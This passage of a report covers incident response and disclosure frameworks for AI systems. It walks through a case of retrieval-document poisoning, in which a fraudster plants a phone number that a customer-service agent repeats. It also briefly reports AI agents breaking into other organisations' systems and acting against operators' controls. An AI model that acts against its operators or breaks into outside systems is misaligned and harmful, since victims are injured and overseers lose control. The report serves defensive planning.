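| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | 1 to 5, and the planning in 7 and 8 |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Improvement | 5 and 7 |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Improvement | 7 and 8 |
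| Post-incident activity | Improvement | 6 and 7 |

Nelson and colleagues rate how important each Subcategory is for incident response. They give High priority to all 32 Subcategories of Detect, Respond and Recover, but to only 7 of the 74 in the other Functions, including those for backups, exercises and the incident plan. They rate logging (PR.PS-04) only Medium. NIST encourages organizations to change these priorities, and a company with an AI agent should probably raise logging to High, since without a log of conversations it cannot find out who received a harmful answer.

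Revision 3 no longer explains how to handle particular kinds of incident, because the details vary too much and change too often for a single document. Nelson and colleagues instead suggest that organisations write procedures for their most common incidents, possibly as playbooks with steps for staff. Organisations can also keep a different life cycle if that works better for them. For example, the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, combines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with phases close to those of the 2012 guide.

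### What METI wants companies to prepare

Under Direction 7, on emergency response, METI wants the response team to have an emergency contact list and a list of everyone it may have to notify. The company should check its legal reporting duties in advance and arrange how departments such as sales and general affairs will help. Executives should be ready to explain the damage to people inside and outside the company.

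Under Direction 8, on recovery, the company decides in advance what it must check before restarting, so that the incident does not recur. It also agrees with outside organisations on how they will cooperate. METI recommends considering drills with other companies, and drills for events other than attacks, such as moving to a new system. For the rental company, a good time for such a drill would be when the developer changes the model, because staff could practise switching the agent off and back on when nothing is wrong.

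An incident with an AI system may not involve an infected machine at all, so METI's advice to secure one may not help.

### A poisoned document collection

Suppose the rental company's agent looks up its answers in 4,000 help articles. A fraudster gets hold of a contractor's password and, over three weeks, replaces the repair line's telephone number in 12 articles with his own. The agent gives this number to 340 customers. When they call, the fraudster asks for their card details.

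The company's usual monitoring would show a valid account editing articles and an agent running without errors, so the first warning would probably be a customer's complaint. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and take the reports seriously. For the rental company, this means training call-centre staff to send such a complaint to the security team, because they might otherwise apologise for a wrong answer and close the case.

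The company could detect the change sooner by monitoring the collection for deviations from an approved version, as it would with a server's settings. A program could compare every telephone number and payment link in the articles with an approved list each night. This check takes little effort, but it would not catch an instruction for customers to ignore a safety recall, so somebody also has to review edits to the articles that could do the most harm.

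Once the complaint arrives, an analyst checks the article behind the answer. If the false number is in the article, the analyst needs to find out who put it there. If it isn't, the model may have generated the number itself or drawn it from another source. The company needs written criteria for declaring an incident, because if the team waits until it knows the cause, the agent could keep giving out the false number for another day.

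### Containing the incident

Switching off the agent is the simplest way to contain the incident, but the company assumes its call centre can replace the agent for only about four hours. A narrower measure is to stop the agent from answering questions about repairs and send those customers to an employee. The team should also block the contractor's account and freeze all edits to the collection.

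Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure may last, such as a few hours, two weeks or permanently. The rental company could switch the agent off entirely for the first hour, while staff check whether the fraudster changed anything besides telephone numbers, and then let it answer questions about deliveries.

Blocking the account does not remove the false number. Many chatbots search a separate index of the articles, which may still contain an old passage after an editor corrects the article. The agent may also have written the number in notes on customers' records. The team has to search all these places and should look for edits from other accounts too. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can make an incident seem smaller than it is and let it continue elsewhere.

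### Evidence to keep

Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders preserve the integrity of incident data and a record of its source. The team should therefore copy the altered articles before anyone corrects them. The last column of the table below is an estimate of what a plan for conventional software would cover.

| Record | Question it can answer | Ordinary incident plan |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and edits | Which account changed which article, and when? | Usually covers it |
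| Earlier versions of each article | What did the article say before? | Covers backups, but perhaps not every version |
| Prompts and answers | Which customers received the false number? | Often omits it |
| Articles retrieved for each answer | Did the altered article lead to the answer? | Often omits it |
| Versions of the model, its standing instructions and the search index | Did another change contribute to the fault? | Covers software versions, but seldom these |
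| The agent's actions in other systems | Did it also issue refunds or change deliveries? | Covers the actions, but not the conversation behind them |

The records of models and prompts matter because the team may not be able to reproduce the incident. According to ExecutiveGov, AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. The developer may also have replaced the model since the first false answer. If the company did not record the model's version at the time, it cannot tell whether a new version made the agent more likely to use the altered articles.

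The company also needs to consider how long to keep conversations. If it deletes them after 14 days, it cannot identify the customers who received the false number in the first week of a three-week attack. But keeping full conversations for longer gives a thief more to steal. As a compromise, the company could delete the full conversations after 14 days but keep a shorter record for six months, with the customer's number, the articles retrieved and the model version. It could still use this record to work out whom to warn.

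The developer may hold records that the company needs, such as those showing exactly which model answered on a given day. Nelson and colleagues recommend including incident disclosure and information sharing in the requirements for suppliers. A company that waits until an incident to ask for these records may find that the developer has deleted them or has no duty to provide them.

### Restoring a trusted version

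Last night's backup contains all 12 false articles, and the latest copy from before the first edit is more than three weeks old. Restoring that whole copy would also undo the legitimate changes made since then, perhaps including a notice about a faulty washing-machine door.

Nelson and colleagues advise weighing speed, precision and reliability, for example when deciding whether to restore only the affected files or all of them. If the logs show that the fraudster used only one account, the company can restore the 12 articles and leave the rest. If it is unsure, it should restore the old collection and have an editor approve each later change before adding it back. This might take several days, so the company could start with the articles that customers use most.

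Staff then rebuild the search index from the restored articles and run a fixed set of test questions, including several about repairs. They should watch the agent's answers closely for a while after it returns to service. The incident ends when the company meets criteria it set in advance, such as a week without a false number, and completes a report on what happened.

The false number also remains in the 340 customer conversations, where it is easy to overlook. The company fine-tuned its model on past conversations and may want to do so again. If the next training set includes these 340, the model could learn the fraudster's number from them, and restoring the articles would not remove it from the model. The data manager should mark these conversations as unsuitable for training.

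### Notification

Nelson and colleagues divide communication about an incident into four kinds, each of which has a different audience here:

- Coordination is with those who help to resolve the incident, such as the model's developer and the contractor.
- Notification goes formally to the customers who received the number and to any authority that the law requires the company to inform.
- Public communication could be a warning on the company's website with the correct number.
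- Information sharing is usually voluntary and helps other companies look for the same fraud.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Developers, researchers and governments share information continuously and in several directions, while an incident report is a formal notice to a designated public body. Telling an industry group about an incident may therefore not fulfill a company's duty to report it.

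The customers gave the fraudster their card details over the phone, so no card data left the company's systems. A reporting rule that covers only leaks from those systems might not apply. Even so, the company should warn the 340 customers immediately, because they can still block their cards. It should not wait for its lawyers to decide whether a formal notice is necessary.

### AI as the target and AI as the source

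In this example, the AI system is the target of an attack. An AI system can also cause an incident by harming others or acting against its operator's wishes. NIST described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk" on the web page for its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents.

 

Nelson and colleagues take the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident from US federal law. An event qualifies if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". It also qualifies if it violates, or threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or the rules on acceptable use. The poisoned collection meets both tests.

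In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists Hugging Face among the victims of developers' agents. The definition works well for an organisation that has been attacked, because it has suffered an intrusion whether a person or an agent carried it out.

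The definition is harder to apply to the agent's operator. The operator's own data may still be secret, correct and available. The operator also started the agent and gave it its accounts, so it is unclear whether the agent lacked authority. The part about policies applies only if the operator had a rule that covered what the agent did. All seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give involve an attacker, so a team that learns from them may spend its first hours looking for an outside attacker when there is none.

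The definition misses some harmful cases entirely. Suppose the rental company's agent tells a customer that a recalled washing machine is safe to use. Nobody has attacked the agent, its data are intact and it has broken no security rule, but the customer's kitchen could flood or catch fire. The company could set a threshold for treating harmful answers as incidents, such as any risk of injury or the same wrong answer to more than 50 customers. This would be more practical than counting every harmful answer, which might bring its team hundreds of reports a week.

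Many incidents belong to both types. The agent was a target when the fraudster changed the articles and a source of harm when it gave customers his number. McGregor, who spoke at NIST's workshop, distinguished between accidents, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse. He added that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. The same request could therefore be an incident at a company that prohibits it and normal use at one that doesn't.

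### NIST's workshop and the planned update of SP 800-61

NIST held the workshop on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society. In the abstracts that NIST (2026) published beforehand, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their incident plans. NIST summarised the results in a report, NIST IR 8621. Participants identified gaps at most stages of a response:

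- Conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.
- Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several tools and services.
- Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened.
- Suppliers may control the technical records and the means of fixing the fault, without a contract that obliges them to help.
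- Automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk.

Participants also called for records of the steps an agent takes between receiving a task and acting on it. These records would help the rental company see why its agent chose a particular article. But a model's written reasoning does not always match what caused its action, so investigators should check the reasoning against the logs of the systems the agent used.

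Some of these problems were already known. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* describes an earlier NIST report that found fragmented logs, few ways to share information about incidents and a shortage of AI specialists.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, possibly in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Part B, which is less certain, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST had proposed a similar division in its workshop slides. The examples of malfunction in those slides included invented answers, encouragement of users' delusions and failures in critical infrastructure.

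Part B could be the more widely needed of the two. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a forecast by the Gartner analyst Craig Porter that at least 80 per cent of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal policy violations, including misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks. The forecast is plausible because every employee and agent can break a policy by accident.

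The two kinds of incident need different specialists, which is a good reason to divide the guidance. A security analyst can block a stolen account but may not know whether advice about a washing machine is dangerous. However, nobody may know in the first hour which kind of incident it is. When the rental company's customer complained about the telephone number, the cause could have been a fraudster or an invented answer. A company should therefore have one procedure for reporting, preserving evidence and limiting the harm, and bring in the appropriate specialists once it has a better idea of the cause.

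The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA deal with agents that act against their operators' controls during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on SP 800-61 Revision 3 and refer to CSF 2.0.

NIST also plans to set up a community of interest on AI incidents and to examine whether its guides to logging (SP 800-92) and sharing threat information (SP 800-150) need changes. According to MeriTalk, NIST has set no deadlines for its planned guidance. A separate ISO/IEC project, 25870, deals with the data that an AI incident report should contain.

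In the meantime, companies can find many of the gaps with a short exercise. The rental company's security chief could pick an answer the agent gave three weeks ago and ask the team to identify every customer who received it, the article the answer was based on and the model version that wrote it. If the team cannot do this in an afternoon, the company should fix its records before writing a longer plan.

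## What organisations disclose and where law relies on the frameworks

Companies usually keep the results of risk assessments and incident exercises private, so customers and regulators have to rely on what companies publish. Since February 2025, AI companies have been able to describe their security in a common format through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

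### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The questionnaire follows the G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. The sixth of the code's 11 actions is to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 asked the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency, to develop a way of monitoring who follows the code. The resulting questionnaire has seven sections and 39 items.

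Security is mainly the subject of question 2g. In the first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, it has five parts:

1. How does the organisation assess cybersecurity risks and implement policies "to enhance the cybersecurity of advanced AI systems"?
2. How does it protect its most valuable secrets, such as unreleased model weights?
3. How does it manage vulnerabilities?
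4. How often does it review its security measures?
5. Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats?

The first part requires a description of an assessment and of a policy, but not the name of a framework. Other questions ask about standards, including 1g on assessing risks, 4h on governance and 5b on identifying AI-generated content. A company that uses the CSF may name it under 1g or 4h and leave it out of its security answer without intending to conceal it.

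*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), published by Japan's communications ministry, MIC, uses the earlier reports to advise companies on answering the framework's questions. For the first part of question 2g, it suggests that a company might describe a risk assessment based on industry standards, guidelines or frameworks, and defences against attacks specific to generative AI, such as checking inputs and outputs, separating permissions and contexts, and cleaning data. The advice is sound, but a company could use it to write a respectable answer without having done much of the work described.

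The glossary in MIC's guide covers six laws, guidelines and frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and MIC's own technical guideline on AI security. It omits the CSF and METI's Cybersecurity Management Guidelines. This suggests that participants see the questionnaire as more about AI governance than cybersecurity, though the glossary doesn't show how many answers cite each document.

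By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had taken part. Nine were Japanese: KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, Fujitsu, Rakuten, NTT, Hitachi and ABEJA. The American participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The organisations' reports differ considerably in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 10 pages in ABEJA's report, 18 in Hitachi's and 23 in Amazon's.

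### Four security answers from April 2025

KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Anthropic answered question 2g differently. KDDI and SoftBank are telecommunications groups, and Preferred Networks and Anthropic develop language models. The table compares their answers with four documents: the CSF, METI's cybersecurity guidelines, NIST's control catalogue SP 800-53, and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

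| Company | Which of the four documents it names | What it does with the document | What it discloses about assessment and policy | Other documents it names elsewhere in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDI | ISO/IEC 27001 | Holds a certificate and manages security according to the standard | Assesses risks under internal rules, according to how significant each system is | AI RMF, AI Guidelines for Business, EU AI Act |
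| SoftBank | None | – | Applies its Information Security Policy, with a chief information security officer, audits and staff training | ISO 31000, AI Guidelines for Business, EU AI Act |
| Preferred Networks | None | – | Has policies and guidelines, and requires security testing of every product | AI Guidelines for Business, QA4AI, OWASP's list of risks for language models |
| Anthropic | None | – | Refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website | – |

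None of the four reports mentions the CSF, METI's cybersecurity guidelines or SP 800-53 in its security answer. Four reports are too few to show how common this is among the other participants. KDDI and Anthropic filed newer reports in 2026, so the table shows their position only as of spring 2025.

The AI Guidelines for Business appear in three of the four reports, but they should not count as METI cybersecurity guidelines because security is only one of their ten principles. KDDI's reference to NIST's AI RMF should not count as a mention of the CSF either.

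KDDI's certificate is the strongest item in the table, because an outside auditor has to check a company before it can get one. But the certificate applies to a management system with a defined scope. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), KDDI explains that it classifies information assets and protects them according to their importance, but it does not specify whether the certificate covers ELYZA, the subsidiary that develops its AI models. A customer who cares about the models has reason to ask for the scope statement that accompanies the certificate.

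SoftBank's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers organisation more than assessment. For highly confidential information, the company grants minimal access and uses multi-factor authentication and encryption "as needed". Its full answer on insider threats is "We have one." In another section, SoftBank describes sorting AI projects into four risk levels, from low to prohibited, based on the EU AI Act, Japanese high-risk sectors and its own criteria, such as the number of users. This method determines how closely executives review a project, but it would not show whether an attacker could get into the project's database.

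Preferred Networks' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the most concrete procedure. The company must test the security of each product, and it chooses the product's safeguards after seeing the results. It also monitors logs and changes in employees' authority for signs of an insider threat. The company acknowledges that it was only considering red teaming for its language model products at the time.

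Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists largely of references to the company's Transparency Hub, including for all five parts of question 2g. This saves Anthropic from maintaining two versions of the information. But the company can edit its website at any time, so somebody who follows a reference a year later may not find what Anthropic was disclosing in April 2025. A short summary in the report itself would have preserved a dated record of the answer.

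Developers also use "cybersecurity" to mean a model's ability to help someone attack other people's computers. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI classifies AI risks with its Preparedness Framework, which scores its models' dangerous capabilities, including this one. A high score for this capability is a good reason to guard the model's weights, but it does not measure how well OpenAI guards them.

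### Naming a framework and describing an assessment

The washing-machine rental company could truthfully answer the first part of 2g in one sentence: "We assess cybersecurity risks using the NIST CSF and METI's guidelines, and have policies based on both." A company that had filled in a Profile for its payroll system but never examined its AI agent could truthfully give the same answer.

Here is a longer answer that it could give after the work described earlier:

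> We keep a separate CSF 2.0 Profile for our customer-service agent and update it whenever the model changes. In March, testers found that the agent could open other customers' records. The database now gives the agent only the signed-in customer's records, and testers found no way around this limit when they tested again in September. The head of IT reviews the agent's permissions every 30 days, and the CISO reports the test results to the risk committee.

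A business customer can use this answer to ask for a summary of the September test or to check whether the supplier has changed the model since then. The company reveals a weakness only after fixing it, so an attacker learns little. OECD rules prohibit confidential information in reports, so a company should not list gaps that are still open.

By this standard, none of the four companies describes a complete assessment. KDDI gives a basis for its ratings and Preferred Networks gives a procedure, but neither reports a finding or anything it changed as a result. Naming a framework has some value because customers then know which documents to request, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the company has carried out an assessment.

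SoftBank and Preferred Networks both report no AI incidents. These reports are hard to interpret without knowing what each company counts as an incident. A company that counts only break-ins could report none even if its chatbot had misled hundreds of customers.

### Self-declared answers

Companies write the reports themselves, and the OECD states on its list of submissions that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publishing. Participants may get recognition under the "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process), but this neither certifies that they follow the code nor endorses their practices.

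KDDI's report attributes the AI Guidelines for Business to MIC and MEXT, Japan's education ministry, when the second ministry is METI. The error is harmless, but nobody corrected it before publication, which illustrates the lack of checking. Readers would find an error about encryption or access controls much harder to spot.

KDDI also drafted its answers with generative AI. In a case study in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), KDDI's representative explains that staff gave a model the questions and it produced drafts from public sources within seconds. Employees then checked the text and made the final decisions. This is an efficient way to avoid leaking secrets, but the draft could contain only what KDDI had already published, so it could not disclose details of an unpublished risk assessment.

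Ema and colleagues consider honesty more important than perfect compliance, and advise companies to write "not yet implemented" where that is true. They see the absence of an ISO-style audit as an advantage because it lets small companies take part. They are right about the burden. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours, and an audit would add weeks. But three to four hours is only enough to summarise an existing assessment.

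### The OECD's analysis of 20 reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an analysis of the first 20 submissions. According to a later OECD page, 25 organisations had reported by the end of that year.

According to OECD (2025), many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help examine a model's behaviour. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. MIC, which drew on the analysis for its guide, adds that many participants test their systems in controlled environments, often isolated from those that serve customers, and that many combine several layers of protection.

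These findings describe what companies reported, so they can't show how well the practices work. Participation was also voluntary, and a company with poor security has little reason to fill in a public questionnaire about it. The gap between large and small firms may partly reflect how well they describe their practices, since a large firm can assign lawyers and policy staff to the form. The analysis is still useful as a list of what companies are willing to disclose, and a participant that does no adversarial testing will now see that its peers do.

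The answers were difficult to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the analysis found wide variance, partly because the form was unstructured, and that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their governance. In November 2025, Ema and colleagues complained that readers could not easily search the reports, which were PDFs, and that an update replaced the earlier version. The OECD now seems to keep earlier reports, since its list at the end of November 2026 included both the 2025 and 2026 reports of companies such as Microsoft and NEC.

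### Multiple-choice answers in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions, and it combines multiple-choice answers with free text. The new form also takes account of AI agents and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). In its contribution to the 2025 handbook, Microsoft had asked for a structure based on roles.

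If question 2g were multiple choice, with the same options for every participant, researchers could count the answers quickly, and companies could not avoid a subject by writing about something else. The form would also be easier for small firms. The parcel company, which rents its language model, would not have to work out what to write about protecting weights it has never held.

However, a list of options makes it easier to name a framework without describing an assessment. If one option were "We assess cybersecurity risks using a recognised framework", the rental company could tick it after six months of work on its agent, but so could a competitor with only a check sheet from 2023 as evidence. In the first version, a reader would at least have noticed that the competitor had nothing to add. The options also show respondents which answers look good. Free-text fields can make up for this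 only if companies fill them in and analysts read them.

A better form would ask, after each ticked box, which AI system the organisation last assessed and when. Answering would take a minute, but it would be awkward for a company that had never assessed one.

Version 2.0 has attracted more participants. By 30 November 2026, the OECD listed 35 reports for 2026 periods, compared with 25 for 2025. NEC, Fujitsu, Rakuten, NTT, Hitachi, KDDI, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had filed new reports. SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and Amazon had pledged in May to use the new version but had no 2026 report on the list. The OECD invites participants to update their reports every year, but the 2025 reports of SoftBank and Preferred Networks were more than 19 months old by 30 November.

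Ten of the 35 reports came from organisations in France, which hosted the launch. The participants included RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a preparatory school in Korea. This breadth is useful for learning about ordinary users of AI, but averages across all participants will become less and less informative about the few companies that hold the most valuable model weights.

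### California's duty to publish a security approach

Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, and the OECD does not fine companies whose answers lack detail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes legal duties. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

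Such a developer must write, publish and follow a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. Among other things, the document has to describe how the developer:

- incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices
- secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents

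SB 53 does not name the CSF. A developer could use the CSF, ISO/IEC 27001 or a RAND security level to answer the first item. Whichever it chooses, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer does not comply with its own published document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

Part two of question 2g in the Hiroshima questionnaire covers much the same measures for protecting weights. However, a developer that promised the OECD it would require two people to approve copying weights, and then dropped the practice, would face embarrassment at most. If it had made the same promise in its California document, it would have to publish the change with a justification within 30 days or risk a penalty.

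The law may also encourage vagueness. A promise that "no single employee can copy the weights" is easy to break, and the breach is easy to prove, so a developer's lawyers have reason to prefer "we use access controls appropriate to the risk", which is almost impossible to violate. The maximum penalty is only 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold, so reputation probably matters more to these companies than the fine. The developer can also redact details to protect trade secrets or its own security. Some redaction is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the developer kept its promise.

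SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so it does little for the customers of the rental company or the parcel company. Neither company is a large frontier developer, and neither has to publish anything about prompt injection.

### Ohio's legal defence for companies that follow a framework

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies a defence against tort claims that a lack of reasonable security led to a data breach. To avoid liability, a company must prove that it maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include the CSF, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 (NIST's requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information) and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, but not METI's guidelines.

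The Act does not require anyone to adopt a programme, but companies have a reason to keep good records because they have to prove their defence. Whether a programme is appropriate depends on the company's size, its activities, the sensitivity of its information, the cost of security tools and the resources available. These criteria fit the CSF well, because NIST also expects organisations to act in proportion to their risk.

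Suppose a furniture shop in Ohio has a CSF Profile for its website and tills. It then adds an AI agent that can read customer records but forgets to include it in the Profile. An attacker uses prompt injection to get customers' bank account details from the agent. The shop would point to its written programme, and the customers would reply that the programme did not cover the system that leaked their data. The Act does not mention AI, so a court would have to decide whether the programme still reasonably conformed to the CSF despite the gap. The shop would be in a much stronger position if it had updated the Profile when it introduced the agent.

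The Act also gives companies one year to conform when the publisher of a framework issues a final revision. The period for CSF 2.0 ended in February 2025, so a company still working from version 1.1 may have lost its defence. NIST's Cyber AI Profile is still a preliminary draft. Even the final version probably would not start a new one-year period, because it applies the CSF to AI rather than revising it.

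Ohio's "safe harbour" defence covers only tort claims over personal information and certain other information about individuals. It would not help a company that had broken a contract, and it does not apply to the theft of model weights. Naming the CSF therefore does not give a developer general legal protection.

### The expectations of New York's financial regulator

A regulator can give a framework influence without making it compulsory. Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), requires the banks, insurers and other financial companies DFS licenses to assess their cybersecurity risks at least once a year. They must also do so when a change in their business or technology materially changes those risks. DFS expects each company to choose its own framework for the assessment, one that suits its operations, and gives the CSF as a commonly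 used example.

In October 2024, DFS explained in a letter to the industry how Part 500 applies to AI. The letter adds no new requirements. It says risk assessments should cover attackers' use of AI, the company's own use and its suppliers' use. It also advises companies to avoid identity checks by text message, voice or video, because AI can imitate people convincingly, and to use digital certificates or physical security keys instead.

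For a bank with an AI agent, this has more force than the Hiroshima questionnaire or the CSF alone. An examiner can ask for the assessment. The bank's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must also sign an annual statement on whether the bank materially complied with Part 500, so they have a personal reason to find out whether the assessment includes the agent. But Part 500 remains the binding text, and a bank with an excellent CSF Profile would still violate it by missing a specific requirement, such as notifying DFS of a reportable incident within 72 hours.

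### Contracts

Contracts can bind companies that no regulator supervises. A New York bank that rents a language model has to manage the risk from its supplier, most obviously by writing its requirements into the contract. Ema and colleagues describe transparency reports as initial material for checking suppliers, with more detail to follow in closer relationships. Preferred Networks found its Hiroshima report useful for this because it gave sales teams clear material for explaining the company's governance to clients.

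A clause that only requires the supplier to "follow the NIST CSF" gives the buyer little protection, because the CSF has no pass mark. After a leak, the parties could spend months arguing over whether the supplier had followed it. The buyer would do better to attach a Target Profile to the contract, with a few measurable settings, a right to see test results and a deadline for reporting incidents. A Japanese buyer will soon also be able to specify a star level under METI's SCS evaluation and add its own requirements for AI.

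Government buyers have the most influence. A 2017 executive order requires US federal agencies to manage their cybersecurity risk with the CSF, and agencies pass security requirements on to their suppliers. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must implement SP 800-171. A contractor that falsely claims to meet such requirements may be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. In May 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not implemented required security controls on an internal system. The settlement did not establish liability.

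### Directors' duties in Japan

Japan has no equivalent of Ohio's list. METI and IPA's management guidelines warn that directors may owe damages after a leak, based partly on the Companies Act. Under that Act, the board of a large company must decide on a system of internal controls, which includes managing the risk of losses. Directors who neglect their duties can be liable to the company, and also to third parties if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

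A court would therefore ask what a careful director should have done in the circumstances. Following METI's ten directions would not automatically settle that question, but it would probably help. Directors who could produce a risk assessment, a budget decision and minutes showing that they had discussed the AI agent could defend themselves more easily than directors who had left everything to the IT department.

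The same records can also be used against them. If the rental company's executives confirmed a check sheet on which the CISO had left the supplier security item blank, and then did nothing for two years, a shareholder could argue that they knew about the gap. Not filling in the check sheet at all would give them little protection, because ignorance is a weak defence for people whose job includes setting up the controls. It is better to record a decision about each gap, with a date and a reason, even if the decision is to accept the risk.

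Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI may make public reporting matter somewhat more. Ema and colleagues write that the law makes businesses responsible for transparency and accountability in AI, and that the government plans to align its national guidelines with the Hiroshima framework. For now, a company that leaves question 2g blank faces no penalty in Japan. If a company does answer it, its directors should read the answer, because a customer or shareholder may later compare it with what the company did.

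## Evidence on what the frameworks cover and whether they reduce harm

What the frameworks cover and whether they reduce harm need separate evidence. A framework that mentions every known risk of AI can still prevent nothing, for instance if companies fill in the forms and change nothing else. Thieves often need only a stolen password or an unpatched server to take model weights, so a framework can prevent many of these thefts without mentioning AI. Following a recognised framework may also protect a company in court without making its systems harder to attack. Researchers have published several studies of coverage since 2023, but there is much less evidence that the frameworks reduce harm.

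### CSF 2.0 and language models

McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024), in *From COBIT to ISO 42001*, compared CSF 2.0 with COBIT 2019 (IT governance), ISO 27001:2022 (information security) and ISO 42001:2023 (managing AI systems). They chose these four from 16 candidates for their broad coverage of governance, risk management and compliance. METI's guidelines were not among the candidates.

They divided security work into seven areas, such as incident response and staff training. In each area, they gave every framework a pass or a fail on whether it leaves room for using language models, whether it deals with the risks of doing so, and whether it meets the relevant parts of the EU AI Act. The table shows the published totals out of seven.

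| Framework | Opportunities | Risks | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| COBIT 2019 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| ISO 27001:2022 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| ISO 42001:2023 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Some totals do not match the individual marks. The CSF's marks add up to four for opportunities and one for risks, and ISO 42001's add up to three for the EU AI Act. The CSF's one pass on risks was for policy and compliance checks, because of its Policy Category (GV.PO).

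The checking procedure was also weaker than it looks. The researchers gave their own assessment to two AI models, ChatGPT-4 and Claude, and repeated the analysis until both models agreed with it. Two human experts then reviewed the result. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that such a small panel may limit how far the findings generalise.

A bigger problem is that McIntosh and colleagues failed the CSF on data security because it has no measures specific to language models, even though they accepted that it offers a broad defence for data. Any framework that avoids naming technologies will do badly by that standard. They also applied the standard unevenly on staff training, where they passed ISO 27001 while noting that it has no explicit directions on language models, but failed the CSF for much the same omission.

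The study mainly considers the risks of using a language model for security work, including misleading content, bias, outdated training data and misclassified incidents. It includes data leakage but omits prompt injection, data poisoning and weight theft. It is therefore closer to the Defend area of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile than to Secure, and a score of two out of seven does not mean that the CSF covers two sevenths of AI security.

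None of the four frameworks has adequate controls for hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, and this finding does not depend on the scoring. A security team that uses a model to summarise threat reports would have to design its own check, such as requiring an analyst to open the original report before blocking anything.

Jakobs, Haufe and colleagues, in *Adapting Cybersecurity Governance Frameworks to Manage Risks in Generative AI Systems*, also conclude that generative AI creates risks that the CSF and ISO 27001 do not cover. They propose a minimal set of AI safeguards to combine with the existing standards. This is probably the right approach, because a company with an AI agent still needs backups and access control.

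NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is meant to fill some of these gaps. The feedback so far, including the workshop comments that Megas and colleagues summarise, can show whether an entry is clear, but not whether a company that follows it will stop more attacks.

### Gaps in AI-specific frameworks

Frameworks written for AI also have gaps. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) audited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, but not the CSF.

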